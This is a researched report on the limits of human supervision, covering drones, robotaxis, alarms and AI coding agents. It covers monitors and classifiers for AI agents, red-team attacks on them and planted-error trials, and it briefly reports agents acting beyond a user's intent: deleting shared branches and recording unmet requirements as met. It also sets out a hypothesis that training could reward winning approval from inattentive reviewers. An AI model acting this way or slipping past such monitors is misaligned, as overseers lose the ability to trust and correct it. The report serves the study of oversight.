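Trend and grouped displays helped most when they saved people work. The Sasol operators could see the order of alarms within one area without searching a list. The nurses did not have to compare columns of figures, and no doctor could have calculated a premature baby's heartbeat patterns by eye. At Halden, the operators already had the necessary screens open and questions directed their attention, so an overview could save them little work.

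The people in these experiments also knew that something was about to happen. A ten-minute alarm flood or a simulated emergency tests how well someone makes sense of a problem once it has started, but not whether a supervisor will still be paying attention after three quiet months. The display that is best for diagnosing a fault may do nothing to make a supervisor look at the screen.

The evidence is weakest on fatigue. Some studies measured self-reported workload at the end of a session, but none tested whether people's responses to alerts got worse over weeks, or whether trend displays or grouped alarms slowed that decline. The claim that trend supervision reduces alert fatigue is therefore still a prediction. Hospitals and security centres that change their displays could test it fairly cheaply by introducing the change in randomly chosen units first and timing responses to the same planted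 alerts in every unit for six months.

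## How much one supervisor can watch

A good display saves a supervisor time, but an organisation still has to decide how many drones, cars or AI agents to give one person. Problems wait in a queue if the person has too many, while someone with too few spends hours with nothing to do and starts to miss problems, as people do on long, quiet watches.

### Fan-out

Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can control the fan-out. In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University proposed estimating it from two times. Neglect time is how long a machine keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again:

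fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone searches by itself for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of new instructions. While it searches, the operator can instruct five others, so the fan-out, the number of drones one operator can handle, is 20/4 + 1, or 6.

That works only if each drone needs help at the moment the operator becomes free. In practice drones wait. The operator may be busy with another drone, may need time to recall what this one was doing, or may not have noticed that it needs anything. In 2008 Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) therefore added waiting time to the formula:

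fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 8 minutes of waiting, the same drone has a fan-out of 20/12 + 1, or about 2.7. When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting in a simulation of drone control, predicted capacity fell by up to 67%, mostly because operators had lost track of what was going on. Capacity fell by 36% even under management by exception, in which the drones go ahead unless the operator objects.

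The revised formula counts waiting as if it used up the operator's time, so its estimate is cautious. An operator with three of these drones would spend only 12 minutes of each 32-minute cycle giving instructions. The figure of 2.7 is better read as a measure of how much work the drones lose, since each is out of action for 12 of the 32 minutes, than as the point at which the operator runs out of time. The waiting time also depends on the size of the fleet, so a wait measured with six drones is a poor guide to the wait with three.

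### Why a supervisor needs spare time

Six drones that each need 4 minutes in every 24 would fill the operator's time completely. Queueing theory shows why nobody should plan for that. In the simplest model, requests arrive at random, take varying lengths of time, and go to one person who handles them in order. If u is the share of time that the person is busy, then on average

wait before help begins = u / (1 − u) × time per request

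When a supervisor is busy 70% of the time, a request waits about 2.3 times as long as it takes to handle. At 90%, it waits 9 times as long. If each request takes four minutes to handle, those waits are about 9 minutes and 36 minutes. The busier supervisor handles 29% more requests, but each one waits almost four times as long. This happens because requests arrive at random and sometimes bunch together, and the supervisor can clear the backlog only in spare time.

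In the running example, a reviewer who is busy for 70% of an eight-hour shift can judge 168 alerts at two minutes each, so the day's 509 alerts need three reviewers. A supervisor who watches trends and handles only 64 cases is busy for about 27% of the shift and could take on a second system of the same size, but only because nobody reads the other cases.

The simple formula assumes an endless supply of requests. With a small fleet the queue cannot grow longer than the fleet, so waits are shorter. If the 20 minutes of neglect and 4 minutes of interaction are averages that vary at random, a queueing model for a fixed fleet gives these results:

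| Drones | Operator busy | Average wait | Drones working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 1.5 minutes | 2.4 |
| 4 | 60% | 2.6 minutes | 3.0 |
| 5 | 72% | 4.0 minutes | 3.6 |
| 6 | 81% | 5.7 minutes | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 10.4 minutes | 4.7 |

Increasing the number of drones from five to eight adds only about one working drone. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the operator in the model never overlooks a request.

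### The 70% guideline

Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested the upper end of the range with 42 US Navy personnel, who redirected simulated Tomahawk missiles in flight to new targets. Each person controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles. Performance and awareness of the situation were significantly worse with 16, and Cummings and colleagues report that this held whether new targets appeared every two minutes or every four. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that performance falls off once operators are busy more than about 70% of the time. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, cites two other studies for the same limit. (It has nothing to do with the 70% rule for how often an automated aid should be right.)

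The limit is approximate because the experiment tested no fleet sizes between 12 and 16, so it could not show exactly where performance begins to fall. It also covered only one kind of task. Air traffic controllers seem to struggle at around the same number of aircraft, but that is probably a coincidence, since the number should depend on how long each vehicle can be left alone and how much attention it then needs.

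In this research, "busy" time usually means time spent carrying out tasks on the interface. Mkrtchyan and colleagues point out that this measure leaves out time spent monitoring, so an operator rated 70% busy may have no rest at all. An organisation that counts reading and watching as work would need a different figure.

Queueing theory doesn't predict a sudden change at 70% either. In the simple model, the wait is 1.5 times the length of a request when the supervisor is busy 60% of the time, 2.3 times at 70% and 4 times at 80%. The guideline is sensible for planning, but a supervisor needs more slack if requests can't wait and less if they can wait until tomorrow.

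### Long, quiet missions

Military drone crews are often bored rather than overloaded. Hart cites a study in which 92% of Predator pilots, whose shifts last 8 to 12 hours, reported moderate to total boredom.

In an experiment at Cummings's laboratory at MIT, Hart gave people a small fleet of simulated vehicles that mostly ran themselves. The fleet searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones with the operator's approval. Three groups had different amounts of required work, all of it light. People in all three made extra work for themselves and ended up about equally busy, and much busier than the task required.

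According to Mkrtchyan and colleagues, Hart's participants were distracted for 44% of the time on average and gave the display their full attention for 34%. Full attention declined from hour to hour. Participants who paid more attention tended to do better, particularly at tracking targets, and the best performer was distracted for only about 10% of the time. The second-best was distracted for about 45% of the time but scored nearly as well by switching regularly between the display and other things.

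A person can evidently look away from a system and still catch its failures by looking back often enough. This agrees with the earlier calculation of how often to check a reliable system, but one successful participant is weak evidence for a strategy.

Mkrtchyan and colleagues tried to teach the strategy to others with chimes that became more and less frequent over a four-hour session. Nine students each did one session with the chimes and one without. Each session had only six targets to find, and the students were free to talk, eat, read and use their laptops.

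The chimes made no significant difference to scores, which were if anything slightly lower with them. Some students found it confusing to be called to a display they were already watching. The most distracted student scored above average with the chimes and below average without them, as the researchers had hoped, but this is a single case.

The students were also unusually good at this work. They were distracted only 12% of the time and kept themselves busy for 14.6% of it, about seven times as much as the task required. They came from MIT, were less prone to boredom than average, and knew that the top scorer would win a $250 gift card. Even so, they paid less attention in their second session than in their first. Several said that once they knew the system, they didn't need to watch it as much to feel that things were going well, a conclusion that experienced employees have had far more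 time to reach.

### Reliance on advice during a long session

A larger experiment, led by researchers at the University of Central Florida, looked at how people use automated advice in such work. 131 students each supervised four simulated drones for two hours and handled about two small tasks a minute. In the harder of the two main tasks, software marked the enemy tanks in a picture, and the student had 20 seconds to approve or refuse a strike. The software was right 86.7% of the time for one group and 60% for the other.

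Accuracy on this task fell during the session, and fell further in the group with the worse software. That group's accuracy held up fairly well for 45 minutes, declined for an hour, then recovered in the last 15 minutes, when students could see from the map that the mission was nearly over. The decline began later than the usual vigilance decrement, which sets in within half an hour. The recovery suggests that motivation had much to do with the decline.

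On the tank task, the students agreed with the software less and less, although the researchers had expected tired students to rely on it more because agreeing saves effort. The students tended to follow it too much at the start and too little by the end, relative to how often it was right. The researchers suggest that judging the advice had become a chore, so tired students ignored it. Neglect may also explain some of the drop, because students left more pictures unopened after the first 45 minutes and so didn't see the advice for them.

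This complicates the usual account of complacency, because people with little to do came to rely less on advice that would often have helped them. An organisation may also be wrong to assume that the worst its supervisors will do is agree with the machine.

### Why the best load lies between the extremes

Textbooks often draw performance against workload as an upside-down U and call it the Yerkes-Dodson law. The original 1908 research related performance to arousal, and later writers substituted workload. Hart notes that researchers had reported steep drops in performance only at high workloads. In Hart's experiment, people with light workloads did better in some respects and worse in others than an earlier group with moderate workloads.

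The case for avoiding very light loads therefore depends mostly on how people respond when a problem interrupts a quiet period, and less on the curve. A supervisor who has been reading a book has to notice the problem, remember what each vehicle was doing and work out what has changed, all of which is waiting time in the fan-out formula. Idle supervisors may therefore be slow to respond even though they have time to spare. An overloaded supervisor responds at once but can pick the wrong problem when several are waiting. People with a moderate load are busy enough to know what is currently happening and still have time to respond.

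No experiment gives a lower limit to match the upper limit of 70%. When a supervisor has little to do, it is probably safest to give them other useful work they can drop at once, such as reading a sample of the cases the automation settled. Hart's participants invented work for themselves anyway, and some of it did harm. The busier operators were better at finding and destroying targets, but their interventions interfered with the software that tracked the targets.

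### Averages and bursts

A supervisor's average workload can be low even if they are sometimes overloaded. Suppose a supervisor is 10% busy for 50 minutes of an hour, and 15 minutes' worth of work arrives in the other ten. The average for the hour is 33%. By the end of those ten minutes the supervisor is five minutes behind, so if problems need an answer within two minutes, some of them will go wrong. A manager who saw only the average might well assign this supervisor more systems.

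Cummings and colleagues describe military operations in general as long periods of inactivity followed by intense action in which decisions can't wait. The refinery operators at Milford Haven faced such a burst in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. Organisations should therefore plan staffing around the busiest few minutes they expect to handle, and use the average workload to check whether operators are likely to get bored.

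Another possibility is adaptive automation, in which the machine takes over more of the work when people are busy and hands it back when they are less busy. Designers can tie the change to a known event, such as the start of a bombing run, but Cummings and colleagues object that this probably won't cope with unexpected events and ignores differences between operators. Measuring the operator's mental state directly would avoid both problems, but when they wrote, the physiological signals were too noisy and varied too much between people for operational use.

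### Remote assistants for driverless cars

Driverless taxis are the largest public example of one person helping many machines. When a car's software is uncertain how to proceed, for instance at a blocked street, it sends a question to a remote assistant. The assistant answers it or suggests a route, while the car normally continues to steer itself. Remote assistants handle only these escalated cases, unlike a driver who supervises an automated car from inside it.

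In February 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, told US Senator Edward Markey in a letter that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. The actual number per assistant is somewhat lower, because not every car is on the road at once. If all of them were, each car would have to need less than a minute of help an hour to keep the assistants busy less than 70% of the time.

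Cruise, a competitor that has since closed its robotaxi business, said in late 2023 that its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time and that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. An assistant with 17 cars that each needed help 3% of the time would be busy for about half a shift. Waymo's ratio suggests that its cars need help less often, although the two companies may count help differently.

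Cars wait much less when assistants share one queue. If requests take 30 seconds and a single assistant is 90% busy, a car waits four and a half minutes on average. If 70 assistants share the requests and are each 90% busy, the average wait is between one and two seconds, because someone is nearly always about to become free. A company with a large pool can therefore keep its staff busy well over 70% of the time on ordinary days and still answer quickly, though the staff may find it tiring.

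The calculation assumes that cars request help independently. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in a spike, and the backlog delayed answers and added to the congestion. An average of 43 cars per assistant doesn't measure how many cars a single event can cause to request help at once, which is the relevant number.

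### AI agents at Anthropic

Office workers are beginning to have the same problem with software. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, studied its own staff, who use AI agents heavily. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the agents employees worked with interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Someone with a 40-hour week who wanted to stay below 70% busy would then have eight hours left for everything else.

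Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. That figure probably overstates the shortage of attention because, as Neely (2026) points out in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, measuring delays by the clock includes the hours after someone has gone home for the night.

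The staff have responded by supervising their agents indirectly. Wilmers and colleagues describe employees who build tools to show what their agents are doing and who monitor whole pipelines of agents. Neely reports that the share of agent sessions spent on this kind of work, which includes managing other agents and checking output, rose from 10% to 22% in six months.

Anthropic has far more agents than its employees could follow. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, proposes that AI companies report, among other things, how well they oversee their agents. Park's Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), gives the company's figures for August. About 30,000 agents were running at once on its most heavily used internal platform alone. Automated monitors covered 100% of agents' actions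 and blocked 0.002% of them, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week.

A rough calculation shows why people don't read every action. If each agent acted once a minute and a person needed ten seconds to judge an action, one reviewer who was 70% busy could follow about four agents. Following 30,000 agents would take about 7,000 reviewers on duty at all times. At the same assumed rate, the monitors would block some 6,000 actions a week, so the number of cases people reviewed would be less than 1% of the number blocked. Agents can also pass work to other agents, so a person who starts one may be responsible for many. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, mentions agents that delegate dozens of tasks.

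At half an hour each, fifty reviews a week would take 25 hours, less than one person's working week. The monitors' hit rate is therefore more likely than human time to limit this oversight, because a person will normally see a harmful action only if a monitor flags it. Even with 100% coverage, which means that a monitor examined every action, the monitors could miss any share of the harmful ones.

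The evaluation group METR reviewed part of Anthropic's own risk assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal risk report from August and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

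Anthropic now plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to its own risk staff's. To verify the oversight figures, Park says, these evaluators would need independent attempts to get past the monitors and the rate at which the monitors detect known misbehaviour. That rate is fairly easy to estimate. If the monitors caught all of 300 planted actions of one harmful kind, their miss rate for that kind would probably be below 1%. With 300 million actions a week, they could still miss many.

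## Human approval of AI agents' actions

Anthropic leaves most of the checking of its own agents to software. By contrast, individual users of coding agents, which write and run software for them, have mostly had to approve any action that might cause damage before the agent takes it.

### How a permission prompt works

A coding agent works in small steps, such as reading a file, editing another or running a test. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve the riskier steps, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Before running a command or changing a file, it showed the user the planned action and waited for a yes or no.

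Approving an AI agent's actions one at a time is alert-by-alert review. It is harder than answering alarms in that a permission prompt appears because of the action's category, whereas a heart monitor sounds because it has measured something unusual. A command that lists the contents of a folder can therefore trigger the same prompt as one that deletes a database. Very few prompts are likely to involve real danger, which can cause the cry-wolf effect. The agent also waits until the user answers, so reading each prompt carefully delays the work.

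Users accepted 93% of approval prompts in Anthropic's earlier figures and 97% by August 2026. Those rates don't prove carelessness, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

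### One dangerous command per tester

In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing the prompts with "auto mode" for most individual and team customers. In this mode, a second AI model acts as a classifier that blocks a risky action or lets it through. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial that compared the classifier with people.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.) The classifier judged the same commands. The published totals give this breakdown:

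| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. If either one could block a command, together they would have caught only 89.6%, because the testers stopped just six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

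Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat. The testers' decline looks like alert fatigue, but some of it may reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click through without reading get there sooner.

Many of the testers were probably not reading the prompts at all. They approved 83% of the dangerous commands near the start of the session, so fatigue during the session can't be the main explanation. The rarity of dangerous commands doesn't seem to be enough to explain the approvals either, since Wolfe's volunteers still found most of their very rare targets. However, those volunteers knew what they were looking for, while nobody had told the testers to look for dangerous commands.

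The main reason for caution about the 13.6% is that the testers were working on an artificial project and had no files of their own to lose. A developer whose company's customer records are at risk has much more reason to read a prompt, and might do considerably better. Anthropic also chose the commands and tested its own product, in support of a change it wanted to make. With more than a thousand testers, chance is not a serious worry, but the people and the commands may still be atypical.

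The trial also reports only hit rates, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. If that rate still held, its sensitivity, d′, would be about 3.9. Ordinary users refuse 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at that rate, their d′ would be about 0.8. These estimates combine figures from different groups and different versions of the software. Even so, the gap is too wide for a difference in caution to explain.

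Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. An AI model judged that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This result agrees with the trial's but is much weaker evidence, because users had chosen their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also leaves out every session that the safety systems failed to flag.

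### Plans and single actions

Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before starting it. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users look at plans more closely.

Users can probably judge an agent's plan better than its individual commands. A plan comes once, before the user has answered dozens of prompts, and it concerns the goal of the work, which the user knows better than anyone. To judge a command, the user has to work out what it will do, and a long command can be hard to read even for a programmer.

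But neither percentage measures how well people detect danger. A user may reject a safe plan because they dislike the design or have thought of a better one. Plans may also need rejecting more often than commands. If the agent misunderstood the request in a third of its plans and one command in a thousand were dangerous, a user who checked both equally carefully would still reject far more plans. In a fair comparison, researchers would hide the same danger in a plan for some users and in a command for others, but Anthropic's trial hid it only in commands.

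A plan can also omit the detail that makes an action dangerous. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated parallel versions of some code. The agent listed branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A plan to remove outdated branches would have looked reasonable without specifying which copies the agent would delete.

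Some developers nevertheless treat the plan as a record of what the agent did. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. They put a lot of work into plans but rarely watched the agent carry them out. Afterwards, several judged its work by the plan instead of reading the code, or took passing tests as proof that the code was right. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more code than anyone can read. One developer, who was working on part of a larger system, still read every line.

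Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked for the same company as the researchers, so the interviews can't show how common each habit is. They do show that when people review only an agent's plan, something else has to check that the agent follows it.

### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people supervise Claude Code. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions, according to the study's text, which The Greek Courier reprinted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.

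Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs attention.

However, the interruption rate may make experienced users look more vigilant than they are, because it counts turns and not actions. Suppose a beginner's turn has 10 actions and an experienced user's has 40. Interrupting 5% of the beginner's turns means one interruption for every 200 actions, while interrupting 9% of the experienced user's turns means one for every 440 or so. Turns were getting longer during the study. The longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. People also interrupt for many reasons, including a change of mind, and the study did not measure how many harmful actions they stopped or missed.

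### A better display and the same missed errors

A clear summary of what the agent did might let people check a whole job at once. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that looks things up on the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants used the agent's ordinary display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Of the 12 attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent did not find the child's price and made an estimate, and only three of the participants noticed.

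The second study compared three kinds of summary. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a checklist of what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. The comparison is rough because the questions differed between summaries. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little besides the process.

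The researchers then built a display around the checklist, with each item linked to its evidence, and tested it against the ordinary display. Each participant judged eight answers, four of which were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people spotted a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

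Accuracy rose by only two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the improvement came from rejecting fewer correct answers. People also felt surer about the 11 errors they missed, but the size of that effect is very uncertain because there were so few participants.

The new display may have raised confidence because it repeated the agent's own mistakes. The researchers wrote the checklist from the agent's account of its work, so the display showed a green tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met. Trend supervision could go wrong in the same way. A chart based on the agents' own failure reports will look reassuring if the agents don't recognise their failures, so the counts need to come from an independent record.

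The participants could search the web and redo the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the display's benefit. Few people would make that effort in ordinary work.

### Checks that could not reveal the defect

A person can check an agent's work carefully and still miss its faults. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two, it failed the tests that participants had to run before submitting the code. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it passed those tests but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

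Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. The researchers traced where the other attempts went wrong:

| Stage | Attempts that reached it, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

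Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. Hardly anyone skipped checking, but people missed the most defects when they had to decide what to check. One program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code would not necessarily have revealed this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it immediately, because the balance should have been zero.

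People usually didn't realize they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 attempts where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, but their confidence barely changed.

A visible failure may have made people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task that had failed its tests, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this is weak evidence, though it fits the earlier finding that failures of automation change people's behaviour more than successes do.

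The overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, since the success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The percentages for the skill groups are rough because each group had only six or seven people, but they suggest that an organisation should choose reviewers who know the work well, even if they have rarely used an agent.

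### A model of a reviewer who tires

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes a simulation in which asking a person to approve every action an agent proposes is less safe than asking about only some. The simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them deliberately hard to judge. Software gives each action a risk score, lets it run if the score is below a threshold, and otherwise sends it to a person.

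The simulated person becomes less reliable with use. After n reviews, the chance that they catch a dangerous action is

r = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)]

where C is the person's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 cases, catches half of the dangerous actions by the 50th, and catches a fifth from the 65th onwards.

Two kinds of miss then pull in opposite directions. A high threshold lets dangerous actions run without review. A low one sends the reviewer so many harmless actions that they are worn out when a dangerous one arrives. Turan looked for the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through:

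| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through | The same if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The result follows from the assumed curve. If the reviewer never tired, escalating every action would miss the least. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a study to measure the curve in real people. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, whereas a half-hour break restored the performance of Mackworth's observers.

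Anthropic's trial gives a rough idea of what a measured curve might look like, and it is very different from Turan's. Turan's reviewer starts out perfect, while the testers caught about 17% near the start and 5% later. If real users perform similarly to the testers, a person is a weak safeguard at every escalation rate, and adjusting how often the agent asks will achieve little. Turan's software also can only run an action or ask a person about it, whereas Claude Code's classifier can refuse it.

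The simulation also illustrates that people may disagree about which actions are dangerous. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions in three roles. The cautious reviewer labelled 45 actions safe, while the pragmatic one labelled 87 safe. Human reviewers surely differ too, so an organisation has to decide as a matter of policy which actions count as dangerous before it can say how many anybody missed.

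### Whether using agents wears down oversight

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervising an agent takes attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the work, all of which they say are weakened by long use of AI systems. They think agents as currently designed make this worse by producing text faster than anyone can assess it and then asking for approval.

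They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on signs of what users like, and a tired user approves plans that are fluent and easy to skim. If training treats approval as success, later versions may become better at winning approval from people who aren't reading carefully, which would make later approvals even less reliable.

Some parts of this argument are much better supported than others. Anthropic's trial and the older research on alarms make it credible that people stop reading prompts within a session. The claim about lasting loss of skill rests mostly on evidence from other kinds of work, developers' self-reports, and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. It is consistent with Bainbridge's argument and the Polish colonoscopy figures, but no study has followed the same supervisors of agents for a year and tested them again. The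 feedback loop is a hypothesis, and a developer could avoid it by auditing approvals against an independent check before training on them, as Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend.

They answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise in advance. Another is that better explanations will solve the problem. They agree that explanations help, but add that these can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust, which is close to what happened with the green ticks. A third is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that safety rules require oversight now, and that training AI on the preferences of inattentive users is a poor way to align it.

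The authors suggest that developers could make users record their own view before they see the agent's, or group related actions into a single review. Employers could plant known errors, rotate staff, enforce breaks, and assign approvals to people who don't gain from them. Experiments on other kinds of monitoring give some support to planted errors and breaks, but the full set of measures is untested. The authors also concede that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that tracking reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance.

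### Automated review, with people kept for high-stakes changes

Mitchell and colleagues want to improve human reviewers' performance, whereas Anthropic's auto mode removes most of the human review. Simple rules first allow actions with little potential for harm, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. A classifier judges the rest in two stages. A quick filter, set to block uncertain cases, checks every action, and a slower stage reconsiders those the filter flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

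A blocked action goes back to the agent, which usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval. This escalation rule produces far fewer interruptions than a prompt for every command.

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the trial's rates, people would answer 10,000 prompts and stop one or two of the ten. The classifier would stop about nine and block about 40 harmless actions, given the earlier false-alarm rate of 0.4%. Nearly one in five of its blocks would involve a dangerous action, compared with one in a thousand of the prompts people answered.

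The classifier may do worse outside the trial. In Anthropic's earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent went beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The safety company Apollo Research then attacked a later version with synthetic cases. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Any flaw in a classifier is also present in every session that uses it, so people still need to check a sample of the actions it allows.

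Anthropic found that in the misses from its earlier test, the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. In one case, the user had asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. The best reason to have the user approve the few actions that nobody can undo is that the classifier can only infer what the user meant. Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers depend on).

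The trial offers no evidence that people do this well. They may approve an ordinary prompt before a high-stakes change as automatically as they approve the others. Making that prompt rare and requiring more than a yes would probably help. For instance, the user could be required to type the name of the database they intend to delete. Someone who expected to delete a test copy might then notice that the agent had picked the real one.

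### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. This category covers certain uses in areas such as recruitment, education and migration, as well as AI in some regulated products. A coding agent is not high-risk under the Act merely because it can delete a database.

Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk systems to make oversight possible. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

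- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt safely.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the amendments to 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone high-risk systems must comply from 2 December 2027, and those built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

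The list does not require a person to approve every action. Someone who watches trends, reads samples and can stop the system could plausibly satisfy it, provided they understand the system well enough to notice when it goes wrong.

The weakest item is awareness of automation bias. In the Berlin experiment with the diagnostic aid, people who had only heard that the aid could be wrong checked it less than people who had seen it fail. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the Act focuses on suppliers and does not adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. Article 14 also doesn't set a minimum number of errors that an overseer must catch. An employer could give someone the training, the display and the stop button, and that person might still approve nearly every dangerous action, as Anthropic's testers did.
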